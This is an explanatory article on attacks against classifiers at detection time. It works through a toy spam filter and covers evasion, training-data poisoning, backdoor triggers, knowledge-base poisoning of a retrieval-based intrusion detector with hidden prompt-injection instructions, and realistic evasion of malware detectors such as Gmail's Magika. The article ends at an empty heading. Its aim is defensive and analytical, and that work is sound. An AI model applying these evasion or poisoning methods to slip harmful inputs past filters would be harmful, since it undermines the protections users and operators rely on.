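# Integrity of a classifier's predictions at detection time

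## Classifiers, detection time and what integrity means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a malware detector sorts files into dangerous and harmless ones. Prediction integrity at detection time is the security property that an adversary, meaning someone who gains from a wrong answer, cannot get one by changing only the input. A spammer who rewords an advert until it reaches the inbox has broken this property without altering the filter.

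Adversarial machine learning includes the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Email is its oldest standard example, but there are many others. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists fraud detection, network intrusion detection, aerial surveillance and web search among the fields in which people change their data to defeat the program that processes it.

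### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most classifiers that separate harmful from harmless inputs compute a numerical score that rises with the signs of harm, then flag any input whose score is above a fixed threshold. The score is based on features of the input, such as a word, a link or the size of a file. In the simplest designs, each feature has a weight, which sets how far it moves the score up or down.

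The weights come from training, in which a learning algorithm goes through examples whose true class people have already marked and finds the weights that give the fewest or least serious errors. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, for example, Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and kept just under 290,000 features. Detection time comes after training, when the classifier receives a new input and returns a prediction. It is also called test, inference, decision or deployment time.

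A toy spam filter with three features is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

score = 2 × (prize words) + 3 × (links) − 1 × (office words) − 4

The filter flags a message when its score is above 0. Prize words include "winner" and "jackpot", and office words include "agenda" and "invoice". The −4 acts as the threshold, since the other terms must add up to more than 4 for the filter to flag a message. A spam message with two prize words, one link and no office words scores 4 + 3 − 0 − 4 = 3, so the filter flags it.

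Real filters of the period were larger but not very different in kind. The most popular type was naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence, and Lowd and Meek show that it reduces to a list of weights and a threshold once one takes logarithms. The weight of a word is

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

that is, the logarithm of how much more often the word turns up in spam than in legitimate mail. Read this way, with natural logarithms, the toy filter's weight of 2 means that a prize word is about seven times as common in spam. The weight of −1 means that an office word is nearly three times as common in legitimate mail.

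A classifier of this sort can err in two directions. A false negative is a harmful input that it passes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless input that it flags. The toy filter makes both errors with no adversary in sight:

| Message | Prize words | Links | Office words | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize spam | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | flagged, correctly |
| Short spam | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | passed: false negative |
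| Colleague's note | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | passed, correctly |
| School raffle notice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | flagged: false positive |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the owner changes the −4 to −1, the filter catches the short spam, which now scores 1, but it also flags the colleague's note, which has the same score as the spam under either setting. One error rate is therefore of little use without the other. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate of both their filters at 10% before comparing false negatives. They conceded that 10% sounds excessive, and attributed part of it to users mislabelling messages.

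A spammer can get the prize message past the filter by adding "agenda", "invoice" and "minutes" to the end. The score drops from 3 to 0, which is not above 0, so the filter lets the message through. Deleting the link would have the same effect, but then nobody could click on the advert. Real filters take more words to evade. Lowd and Meek estimate that 150 well-chosen words or fewer would get half of the blocked spam past either filter, even if the spammer had no feedback from it. If the spammer could learn from test messages, 30 words would be enough. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, apparently because so much spam already contained random words.

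Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure any of this. They come from test messages collected in the same way as the training messages, and they carry over to new mail only if it resembles the old. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker who controls some of the inputs can easily break it. Dalvi and colleagues observe that learning methods that cope with drift over time still do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier itself, such as spammers adding office words because those words help their messages pass the filter.

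### Three axes for sorting attacks

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) and the same group's 2010 revision. Both sort attacks along three axes.

Influence describes what the adversary can reach. A causative attack works through the training data, as in poisoning, while an exploratory attack uses only the inputs to the trained classifier. Security violation describes the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack stops legitimate use, usually through false positives. Specificity describes how narrow the adversary's goal is. A targeted attack aims to have a particular input misclassified, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any input from a broad class. The 2010 paper treats all three as matters of degree, especially specificity.

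Its own examples, all set around a spam filter, fill the resulting table as follows:

| Influence and specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any of several spams | Mis-train the filter to block normal mail broadly |
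| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one inbox with unwanted replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam that will pass | Flood any of several inboxes |

The evasion attack, in which someone alters an input at detection time so that an unchanged classifier mislabels it, is the exploratory integrity attack. The spammer with the three office words belongs there. According to Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, so do most of the known attacks that spammers have used against deployed filters. (Huang and colleagues also added a third kind of violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the classifier's answers.)

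The word "exploratory" is slightly misleading. Under the 2006 wording, attackers try to discover information about the classifier, for instance by probing it. Under the 2010 wording, they only have to exploit its mistakes without affecting training. A spammer who guesses at three office words to include in a message, sends it once and never learns what became of it would therefore count, despite having learned nothing about the classifier.

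Specificity affects what counts as a good result. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 disguised messages. A spammer with one particular advert to deliver will probably fail, but a spammer with a hundred different campaigns who only needs one of them to get through will probably succeed.

In the example given for the exploratory availability cells, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the forged sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce messages and angry replies. These are not spam, so the attack can work even if the filter makes no mistakes. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type on the learning component of a system. They suspected that an adversary who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it. Biggio and Roli (2017) leave the corresponding cell blank in the table in *Wild Patterns*, their survey of the field.

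### Two meanings of integrity

For Barreno and colleagues, a classifier is meant to keep attackers away from whatever it protects, and integrity fails when a harmful input gets past. If an adversary instead forces a false alarm, they count it as a violation of availability. The 2006 version required more for an availability violation, with so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. A single forced false alarm is hard to classify under that wording as a violation of either integrity or availability.

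The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes integrity from availability differently. Its March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform and "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". The definition does not depend on the direction of the error. Availability concerns whether other users can get timely and reliable access to the service. The only availability attack the taxonomy describes that needs nothing more than queries to a deployed model is the energy-latency attack, which increases the time and power the model uses. Evasion is indexed under integrity alone.

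The definitions differ partly because the older taxonomy deals only with two classes, harmful and benign, and leaves anything beyond that to future work. Much of the later research concerns image classifiers with hundreds of classes. When such a classifier mislabels an altered photograph as "ostrich", the error is neither a missed harmful input nor a false alarm, so a definition based on false negatives doesn't cover it, while one based on the adversary's objective does.

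The choice matters for two-class filters as well. For example, a shop's weekly newsletter might quote a customer review. The newsletter normally contains one link and two office words, so the toy filter gives it 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 and lets it pass. A rival posts a review containing one prize word and one link, and the shop's software copies the review into the next issue. The score is now 2 + 6 − 2 − 4 = 2, so the newsletter goes to subscribers' spam folders. The rival changed only an input at detection time, and the newsletter is still legitimate mail. This is an attack on availability under the 2010 taxonomy, but it violates integrity under the NIST definition because the false alarm is the answer the rival wanted.

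A tester who takes integrity in the older sense collects spam, lets a simulated spammer disguise it, and counts how many messages pass. The test uses legitimate mail only unaltered, to set the threshold. Under the NIST definition, the tester also needs a second experiment that starts from legitimate messages. The tester finds which parts of them an outsider can write, such as reviews, quoted replies or the sender's name, fills those parts with the worst content available, and counts how many messages the filter then flags. The simulated attacker in this experiment controls only one paragraph of someone else's message, whereas the spammer writes a whole message. Suppose 30 of 1,000 disguised spams pass, and the filter flags 400 of 1,000 tampered newsletters. A tester using the older definition would report an integrity failure rate of 3% and might never discover the 40% failure rate on tampered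 newsletters.

Changing the toy filter's −4 to +1,000 would make it flag practically everything. It would then have almost no false negatives, and so nearly perfect integrity in the older, narrower sense. Barreno and colleagues would not call it a good filter, because it would completely fail their availability goal, but the integrity figure would not show this failure. A claim that gives the share of attacks stopped should therefore also give the false positive rate at the same threshold.

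Prediction integrity is the NIST sense of integrity limited to detection time. It means that an adversary cannot get a wrong answer that serves them, such as spam let through or a newsletter blocked. Early experimental work on spam and malware mostly covers the first kind of error, where something malicious gets through. The model of Dalvi and colleagues does not let the adversary alter innocent messages at all, so it rules out by assumption a rival's attempt to get a legitimate newsletter blocked. Good results in such a model are evidence about false negatives, but resistance to forced false alarms needs separate evidence.

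### From spam filters to neural networks

The first systematic attacks assumed an attacker who knew a lot about the classifier. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game and computed the disguise that takes the least effort for a spammer who knows a naive Bayes filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, removed the assumption of complete knowledge. Their attacker learns about a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted features as the toy filter does, by sending it inputs and reading the answers. Two groups working independently published widely applicable attacks on non-linear models in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 despite the later year, used the gradient of the score to get malicious PDF files past neural networks and other non-linear detectors.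 The gradient gives the direction of change that lowers the score fastest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found barely visible changes that made deep networks mislabel every image they tried, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Many later papers begin the history of these attacks with the image results, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Vassilev and colleagues begin in 1988 with work by Kearns and Li, but that work concerns errors planted in training data, and Barreno and colleagues classify it under causative attacks.

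## Telling a detection-time attack from poisoning

When a harmful message gets past a filter, someone may have changed the message or someone may have changed the filter. Evasion changes the message. Poisoning changes the filter, by altering its training data, or the model during training, so that it errs later. The wrong answer can look the same in both cases, as the toy filter shows with the prize spam, which has two prize words and one link:

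| Case | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2×2 + 3×1 − 1×0 − 4 | 3 | flagged |
| Evasion: three office words added | 2×2 + 3×1 − 1×3 − 4 | 0 | passed |
| Poisoning: link weight pulled from 3 to 0 | 2×2 + 0×1 − 1×0 − 4 | 0 | passed |

In an evasion attack, the spammer changes the message and the classifier's weights stay the same, whereas in a poisoning attack the spammer sends the original advert unchanged.

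To see how training data can move a weight that far, suppose the filter learned its link weight from 1,000 spams, of which 600 had a link, and 1,000 legitimate messages, of which 30 did. Links are then 20 times as common in spam, and the naive Bayes formula gives a weight of log 20, or about 3. Now the spammer gets 1,425 dull messages with links into the legitimate pile. The share of legitimate messages with a link rises to 1,455 out of 2,425, which is also 60%, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is log 1 = 0. (This ignores what the planted messages do to the other weights.)

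That is more planted mail than genuine legitimate mail, but attackers who choose their examples carefully can do damage with much less. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that used LASSO, a training method that gives many features a weight of exactly zero. Poisoning less than 5% of the training set made LASSO's choice of features almost random.

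### How the two attacks differ

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The input, or part of it | Training examples, labels, training code or the model |
| When the harm appears | As soon as the input arrives | Once the corrupted model is in service |
| Whom it affects | Whoever relies on the answer to the altered input | Anyone from one chosen victim to every user |
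| What traces it leaves | An altered input, an unchanged model | Planted training examples, changed weights, sometimes lower accuracy |
| Which remedies work | Training on altered inputs, proofs about predictions | Vetting the data, limiting each example's influence, retraining |

An attacker can interfere with training in several ways. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes three common arrangements that expose a developer: training a model from scratch on data collected from outside, adapting a pretrained model downloaded from an untrusted source, and paying someone else to do the training. An attacker may not need access to the labelling process. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) attacks image classifiers with poisoned pictures that an expert would consider correctly labelled. According to the paper, an attacker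 could put these pictures online and wait for a program that collects training images to pick them up.

The number of people affected depends on the type of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate across ordinary inputs, while targeted poisoning causes the classifier to misclassify a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on a subpopulation, such as all inputs that share certain features.

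Indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in the standard performance figures, but targeted poisoning may not. With its link weight at 0, the toy filter still classifies two of the four earlier messages correctly, as before, because it now misses the prize spam but no longer flags the school raffle notice. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would see no change, but counting false negatives and false positives separately would show that both spams now pass.

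*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) measures this collateral damage with the performance drop ratio, which is the poisoned classifier's performance divided by the clean one's. The same ratio is easier to notice in a classifier that rarely makes errors, so an attacker has less room to damage it undetected. If accuracy falls from 99% to about 98%, the ratio is 0.99 and the number of errors nearly doubles. A fall from 80% to 79.2% gives the same ratio but only 4% more errors.

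Poisoning needs a different remedy from a detection-time attack because it changes the classifier itself. Blocking the spammer's address stops the disguised messages, but a poisoned link weight stays at 0 and lets other people's spam through as well. The operator has to find the planted examples, remove them and train again. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method of finding them, which leaves out any training example that lowers accuracy when added. It should work best against indiscriminate poisoning, since a targeted attack may not lower accuracy.

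Another defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a planted example can corrupt only one vote. The defence does little against the three office words, because every model may have correctly learned that office words are more common in legitimate mail.

### Why clean data are not enough

The toy filter's original weights contain no trace of an attacker, and three words still defeat it. The usual mathematical guarantee for machine learning explains why. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, state it as

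P( |r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ĥ is the classifier that training produced, h\* is the best one the method could have produced, and r is the expected loss, roughly the average error on inputs drawn from some fixed distribution. With enough training data, ĥ is very likely (probability 1 − δ) to be nearly as good as h\* (within ε).

This guarantee covers only average performance on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Papernot and colleagues point out that a classifier can misclassify almost every input in a region where inputs rarely fall and still have excellent accuracy. Suppose one message in 10,000 is spam with three office words. A filter that misses every such message loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A spammer who discovers this will send only messages of that kind, and the filter will miss them all.

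Vetting the training data therefore removes poisoning as a cause of wrong answers but does not prevent detection-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues similarly observe that adding a second kind of input, such as text alongside images, and training only on clean data does not seem to make a model more robust.

Resistance to evasion does not protect against poisoning either. Suppose the owner gives office words a weight of 0, so adding "agenda" and "invoice" cannot lower a score. If poisoned data then pull the link weight to 0, the prize spam scores 4 − 4 = 0 and passes without being altered, even though the filter still resists added office words. More generally, a defence against evasion aims to keep the answer the same when someone alters the input. If training has made the answer wrong for the original input, the defence keeps it wrong for the altered versions too. *Poison Frogs! Targeted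 Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* presents targeted poisoning as the option for attackers who cannot change the input at detection time, for instance because the victim writes the email.

An attacker can also use poisoning to prepare for evasion. Xiao and colleagues describe a spammer who corrupts the training data so that the filter's selected features exclude words that are common in the spammer's own adverts. Someone who tested the filter afterwards would find an evasion weakness and might never suspect that an attacker had created it.

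### Backdoors

A backdoor is a flaw planted in training that produces a wrong answer only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose the spammer plants spam containing the word "marzipan" in the training data, labelled as legitimate, until the filter gives that word a weight of −10. The prize spam with "marzipan" added then scores 3 − 10 = −7. Any message without the word gets the same score as before, so testing the filter on ordinary mail doesn't reveal the backdoor.

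Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker must train the model to associate a trigger with a wrong prediction, then supply that trigger at test time. Control of the training code can replace control of the training data. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings to trigger errors in face recognition.

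A backdoored input looks like evasion to anyone who sees only the input, because in both cases someone added a word and the classifier's answer changed. The attacks differ in where the weakness came from. Adding office words helps a spammer evade a filter because those words really are more common in legitimate mail, while adding "marzipan" helps only if someone has tampered with the training data to make the filter treat it as a sign of legitimate mail.

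In practice, a detection-time attack can be hard to tell from poisoning. According to work summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Other researchers have constructed planted flaws that are undetectable in theory, though it is not clear that they are practical. Good results in evasion tests don't rule out a trigger that the testers never tried, so someone who claims prediction integrity for a classifier trained elsewhere should say why they trust the training.

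### Classifiers that retrain on live traffic

So far the weights have been fixed at detection time, but many security classifiers are retrained on the inputs they receive because spam and network traffic change. An input that evades the classifier today can then become a training example tomorrow. If the toy filter's owner retrains it on delivered mail and treats unreported messages as legitimate, the spammer can plant 1,425 messages with links by evading the filter, without breaking in.

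Xiao and colleagues mention a more direct route in collaborative spam filtering. The provider retrains the filter on mail that users have labelled, so a spammer can open an account and label the mail it receives however they like.

Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning attacks. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail's spam filter in the hope of mistraining it. Someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to have the family misclassified. All three attacks relied on the model being updated after release.

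The amount of traffic such an attack needs depends on how the classifier discards old inputs. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple detector that averages recent inputs to get a centre and flags any input further than a distance r from it. The attacker can add traffic but cannot change existing traffic. The best strategy is to send inputs that lie just within distance r of the centre, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts each one as normal and includes it in the average, which moves the centre a little towards the attack.

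In one version, the detector always gives a new input x the weight 1/n:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Each planted input then moves the centre by r/n. If n is 1,000 and the planned attack lies 5r from the centre, the attacker needs 4,000 inputs to move the centre by 4r, at which point the attack looks normal. If the detector instead keeps all past inputs, n grows with each input and the steps become shorter, so the same shift takes about 1,000 × (e⁴ − 1), or nearly 54,000 inputs. The number of inputs required therefore grows linearly with the distance if the detector discards old inputs, and exponentially if it keeps them all. But a detector that keeps them all also adapts badly to legitimate changes in traffic.

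These figures assume that only the attacker sends traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker's gain has a strict upper limit if the attacker's share of the traffic is capped, or if the operator stops the process when false positives exceed a set rate. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits agreed with the theory. An operator who must retrain therefore has better evidence for limiting each source's contribution than for using a longer memory.

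The detector classifies the 4,000 inputs as normal, and they do no harm when they arrive, so none of them is a missed attack. A log of wrong predictions would contain only the last step, when the real attack passes unaltered. An investigator who looked only at that input could mistake the case for evasion or an ordinary error.

### Classifiers that look things up

Some newer detectors use retrieval-augmented generation. For each input, they retrieve similar labelled examples from a knowledge base and give them to a language model, which classifies the input. An attacker who can add records to the knowledge base can change the prediction without altering the input or the model's weights.

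Authorities disagree about what to call an attack that plants bad records in a system's knowledge base. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection, an attack on a deployed system through material that the system reads. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines data poisoning as manipulation of training data but also includes "poisoning of data used during inference" or retrieval. In practice, the attack resembles evasion because it does harm as soon as the system retrieves the bad record, without retraining, but the remedy is to find and delete the planted data, as in poisoning. Anyone making a claim that covers "poisoning" or "evasion" should specify whether it includes the knowledge base.

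*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how poisoning affects a detector of network attacks. The detector's knowledge base held 2,000 records, 200 for each of ten classes (benign traffic and nine kinds of attack). For each query, the system retrieved five records and passed them to Mistral-7B, a small language model. The simulated attacker relabelled records of attack traffic as benign and put them back, so that the system would retrieve them when it saw new attacks. The researchers ran 499 queries under three random seeds.

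The results are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms for each class and average over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. The defence compares each record with the typical record of its stated class and moves mismatched records down the ranking.

| Planted records, relative to the base | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.270 | 0.274 |
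| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The attack works, but it requires many planted records. In a separate run, one or two planted records changed nothing, apparently because the other retrieved records outweighed them.

Apurba and colleagues report that the defence achieves 57% "recovery" at the highest poisoning rate, meaning that the defended score is 57% of the clean, undefended system's score. Without the defence, the poisoned system reaches 62% by the same measure. At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the defended scores are at or below the undefended ones, which the researchers acknowledge and attribute to useful records being displaced. They also set up the defence using a clean knowledge base, and did not test it against an attacker who designs records to get around it.

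The detector was weak even before the attack. XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, scored 0.678 on the same queries without any attack. Macro-F1 also doesn't separate attacks passed as benign, which is what the attacker wants, from attacks mistaken for another kind of attack. The study is decent evidence that an attacker can reach the detector through its knowledge base, but weak evidence of how much damage a better detector would suffer.

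The same experiment included instructions hidden in a retrieved record, such as a note that the traffic had already been verified as benign. These instructions changed the label in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when each query retrieved five records, and in 35% to 55% when it retrieved only one.

### Working out which attack occurred

Investigating a wrong prediction requires the input exactly as it arrived, the weights in use at the time, any records the classifier consulted, and the training data with dates and origins. A reference classifier trained on data the suspected attacker could not have reached also helps, but it may be impossible to build if nobody recorded where the data came from. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) treats poisoning as harder to detect in that situation, because no part of the data is known to be clean.

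The following questions are best asked in this order, because the early ones take little effort and rule out causes that would make the later ones harder to answer.

1. Are the weights in service the ones that training produced? If not, someone may have replaced or tampered with the stored model, and the training data may be innocent.

2. Did the classifier consult stored records? If so, run the same input again with a trusted earlier copy of the records. If the answer is now right, suspect the knowledge base. Tools exist for finding the planted text: RAGForensics, tested on three attacks and three data sets in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), identified poisoned texts with over 97.4% accuracy and missed fewer than 3.2% of them.

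3. Does the input contain something that an attacker had reason to add, and does removing it correct the answer? If so, as with the three office words, the cause is evasion or a backdoor, and question 4 separates them. If not, go to question 5. The attacker's motive matters here, because removing one word can also correct an honest mistake. The school raffle notice scores 1, and without its prize word it would score −1 and pass.

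4. Does the same added content mislead the reference classifier? If it does, this is probably evasion. If it does not, but it changes the deployed classifier's answer on many unrelated inputs, suspect a backdoor. The second observation isn't enough without the first, since Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion patterns that work on most images and carry over from one neural network to another. Content that works only on this input and this classifier is more likely to be evasion tailored to both.

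5. Does the reference classifier get the unaltered input right? If it also gets it wrong, the likeliest explanation is an ordinary error, like the short spam that scores −2 with or without the poisoned link weight. If it gets it right, suspect poisoning, but look for the training examples responsible, because two honestly trained classifiers can disagree about a borderline input. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes methods that start from the misclassified input and trace it back to training examples, either by repeatedly grouping and discarding examples or by estimating each one's influence. It found that two of them do worse when the training data are unbalanced. Security data often are: over 97% of the traffic in the data set that Apurba and colleagues used is benign.

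6. If there are planted examples, did they first arrive as inputs to the live classifier? If they did, the attacker used the retraining loop. Removing the examples and retraining will then fix the weights only until the next update, unless the operator also changes which inputs the classifier may learn from.

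## Stating what must be protected and against whom

A tester has to decide in advance what an attacker might try and which results would count as failure. A threat model guides both decisions by stating what the adversary wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. A requirement such as "predictions must be trustworthy" doesn't specify enough to guide them.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and cost

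The goal is the wrong answer the adversary wants. The toy spam filter has at least two adversaries, a spammer who wants the prize spam delivered and a rival shop that wants the newsletter blocked. They write different parts of different messages, so the filter needs a separate requirement for each adversary.

The goal should refer to the whole system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk attacks, such as those that rely on many test queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one model is not enough.

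In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little beyond the model's answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues call anything in between grey-box, for example when the adversary knows the model's design but not its weights.

Capability covers which parts of the input the adversary can change, what changes they can make, and how many inputs they can submit.

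An attack is worth making only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose disguising a spam campaign costs $50 and a delivered campaign earns $200. If 37% of attempts succeed, the average attempt earns $74, which is more than it costs. A defence that cuts the success rate to 20% reduces the average to $40, so the spammer loses money even though one attempt in five still gets past the filter.

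Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

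For the toy filter, the two requirements might look like this (the limits and pass marks are invented):

| | Spammer | Rival shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a spam message delivered | Get the newsletter flagged |
| Knowledge | All weights and the threshold | All weights and the threshold |
| Capability | Add up to two office words | Write one review of up to 50 words |
| Cost | An hour's work per campaign | One review per newsletter |
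| Pass mark | At least 90% of spam stays flagged, with at most 1% false positives on ordinary mail | The filter flags at most 2% of tampered newsletters |

### The allowed set and robust risk

The capability and cost rows determine the allowed set A(x), which contains every version of an input x that the adversary may submit. For the spammer, A(x) contains the original message, since the spammer can leave it unchanged, and every version with one or two office words added.

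Every member of A(x) should have the same true class as x. If the spammer could delete the whole advert and leave only a meeting agenda, the filter would be right to let the result through.

Robust risk is the expected value of the worst error over the allowed set:

R(f) = E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the classifier, y is the true class of x, L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs. In the simplest case, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, R(f) is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed version gets a wrong answer. Ordinary risk is the same formula without the maximum. The adversary therefore chooses the worst alteration of each input but does not choose the original inputs, which come from the test data.

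A detector of harmful inputs needs a one-sided version, because the spammer only wants false negatives. The robust detection rate is

D = P( f flags every x′ in A(x), given that x is harmful )

measured at a fixed false positive rate. The toy filter makes D easy to calculate, since each office word lowers the score by 1. The prize spam scores 3, so its lowest score is 1 if the spammer may add two words, and it counts as robustly detected. If the spammer may add three words, the lowest score is 0 and it doesn't count.

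For the rival shop, the corresponding figure is the share of harmless inputs for which no allowed version triggers the filter.

### Allowed sets given by a distance

Research on image classifiers usually defines A(x) as every input within some distance ε of x. Two distances are especially common:

- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8.
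- The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many.

A third, l0, counts how many features changed, whatever the size of each change.

These limits make some sense for pictures but less for spam. A person decides what a picture shows, so a change too small for that person to notice doesn't change its true class. The toy filter represents the prize spam as the point (2, 1, 0), for two prize words, one link and no office words. The table compares the attack from the first section with the worst points within a distance of 1 of that point.

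| Altered message | Prize words | Links | Office words | l-infinity | l2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst within l-infinity distance 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | −3 |
| Worst within l2 distance 1 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1 | −0.74 |
| Three office words added | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first message passes the filter but has lost its link, so nobody can click on the advert. The second contains a fifth of a link, so nobody could send it. Only the third works as an attack, but both distance limits exclude it, so a filter could pass a test against either limit and still fail against this three-word attack.

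Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, make a similar objection to counting changed bytes in malware. A file is malicious if it does malicious things, however many bytes the attacker changes, and changing a hundred bytes inside a hidden comment is no more obvious than changing ten. They still report the number of changed bytes because it roughly measures how hard the attack is and helps to compare defences.

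### Changing features and changing objects

The message with a fifth of a link illustrates a general problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier works on, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as emails and programs. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). For software, this mapping usually can't be reversed, so an attacker who finds numbers that fool the classifier may be unable to build a program that has them.

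A real attacker applies a series of operations T to the object, and the classifier then sees φ(T(z)). Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realisable change:

1. *Available transformations.* The attacker must be able to make the edit. Someone might be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any without breaking it.

2. *Preserved semantics.* The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the paper defines this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.

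3. *Plausibility.* The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This often requires human judgement.

4. *Robustness to preprocessing.* The change must survive any steps that do not involve machine learning. An attacker might add permissions to an Android app to make it look harmless, but a tool that strips out unused permissions would undo the attack.

A(x) then consists of the features of every object that the attacker can produce under these conditions.

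Real edits often change more than the attacker intended. Suppose the spammer adds the three office words by pasting in a standard meeting footer, which also contains a calendar link. The office words lower the prize spam's score by 3, but the link raises it by 3, so the filter still flags the message. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance.

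The paper also proves that an attack on an object can exist only if there is an attack on its features within the limits that real objects obey. It then shows that such an attack on the features, though not enough by itself, guarantees an attack on the object if the attacker also knows operations that can produce any permitted change in the features.

A defender can therefore work with features alone, provided that the feature limits include every change a real edit can make. Then, if no change within those limits fools the classifier, no real edit will. A proof for l2 distance 1 would not be enough for the toy filter because that limit excludes the three office words.

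A classifier can be vulnerable even under realistic conditions. Using a data set of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted working code from harmless apps into malware. The modified malware evaded both a well-known malware detector and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Each evasive app took a few minutes on average to generate.

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, obtained similar results on Gmail. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's type and route it to a suitable malware scanner, so an attacker who disguised a PDF as another type could avoid the PDF scanner. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time when the researchers ignored whether files still worked. In tests on seven common formats, 13 bytes were enough to reach the same success rate with working files.

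To get a malicious PDF through Gmail, they also had to remove its ".pdf" extension, because a separate rule apparently sent files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file, and it still opened on one version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

### Working out the metrics

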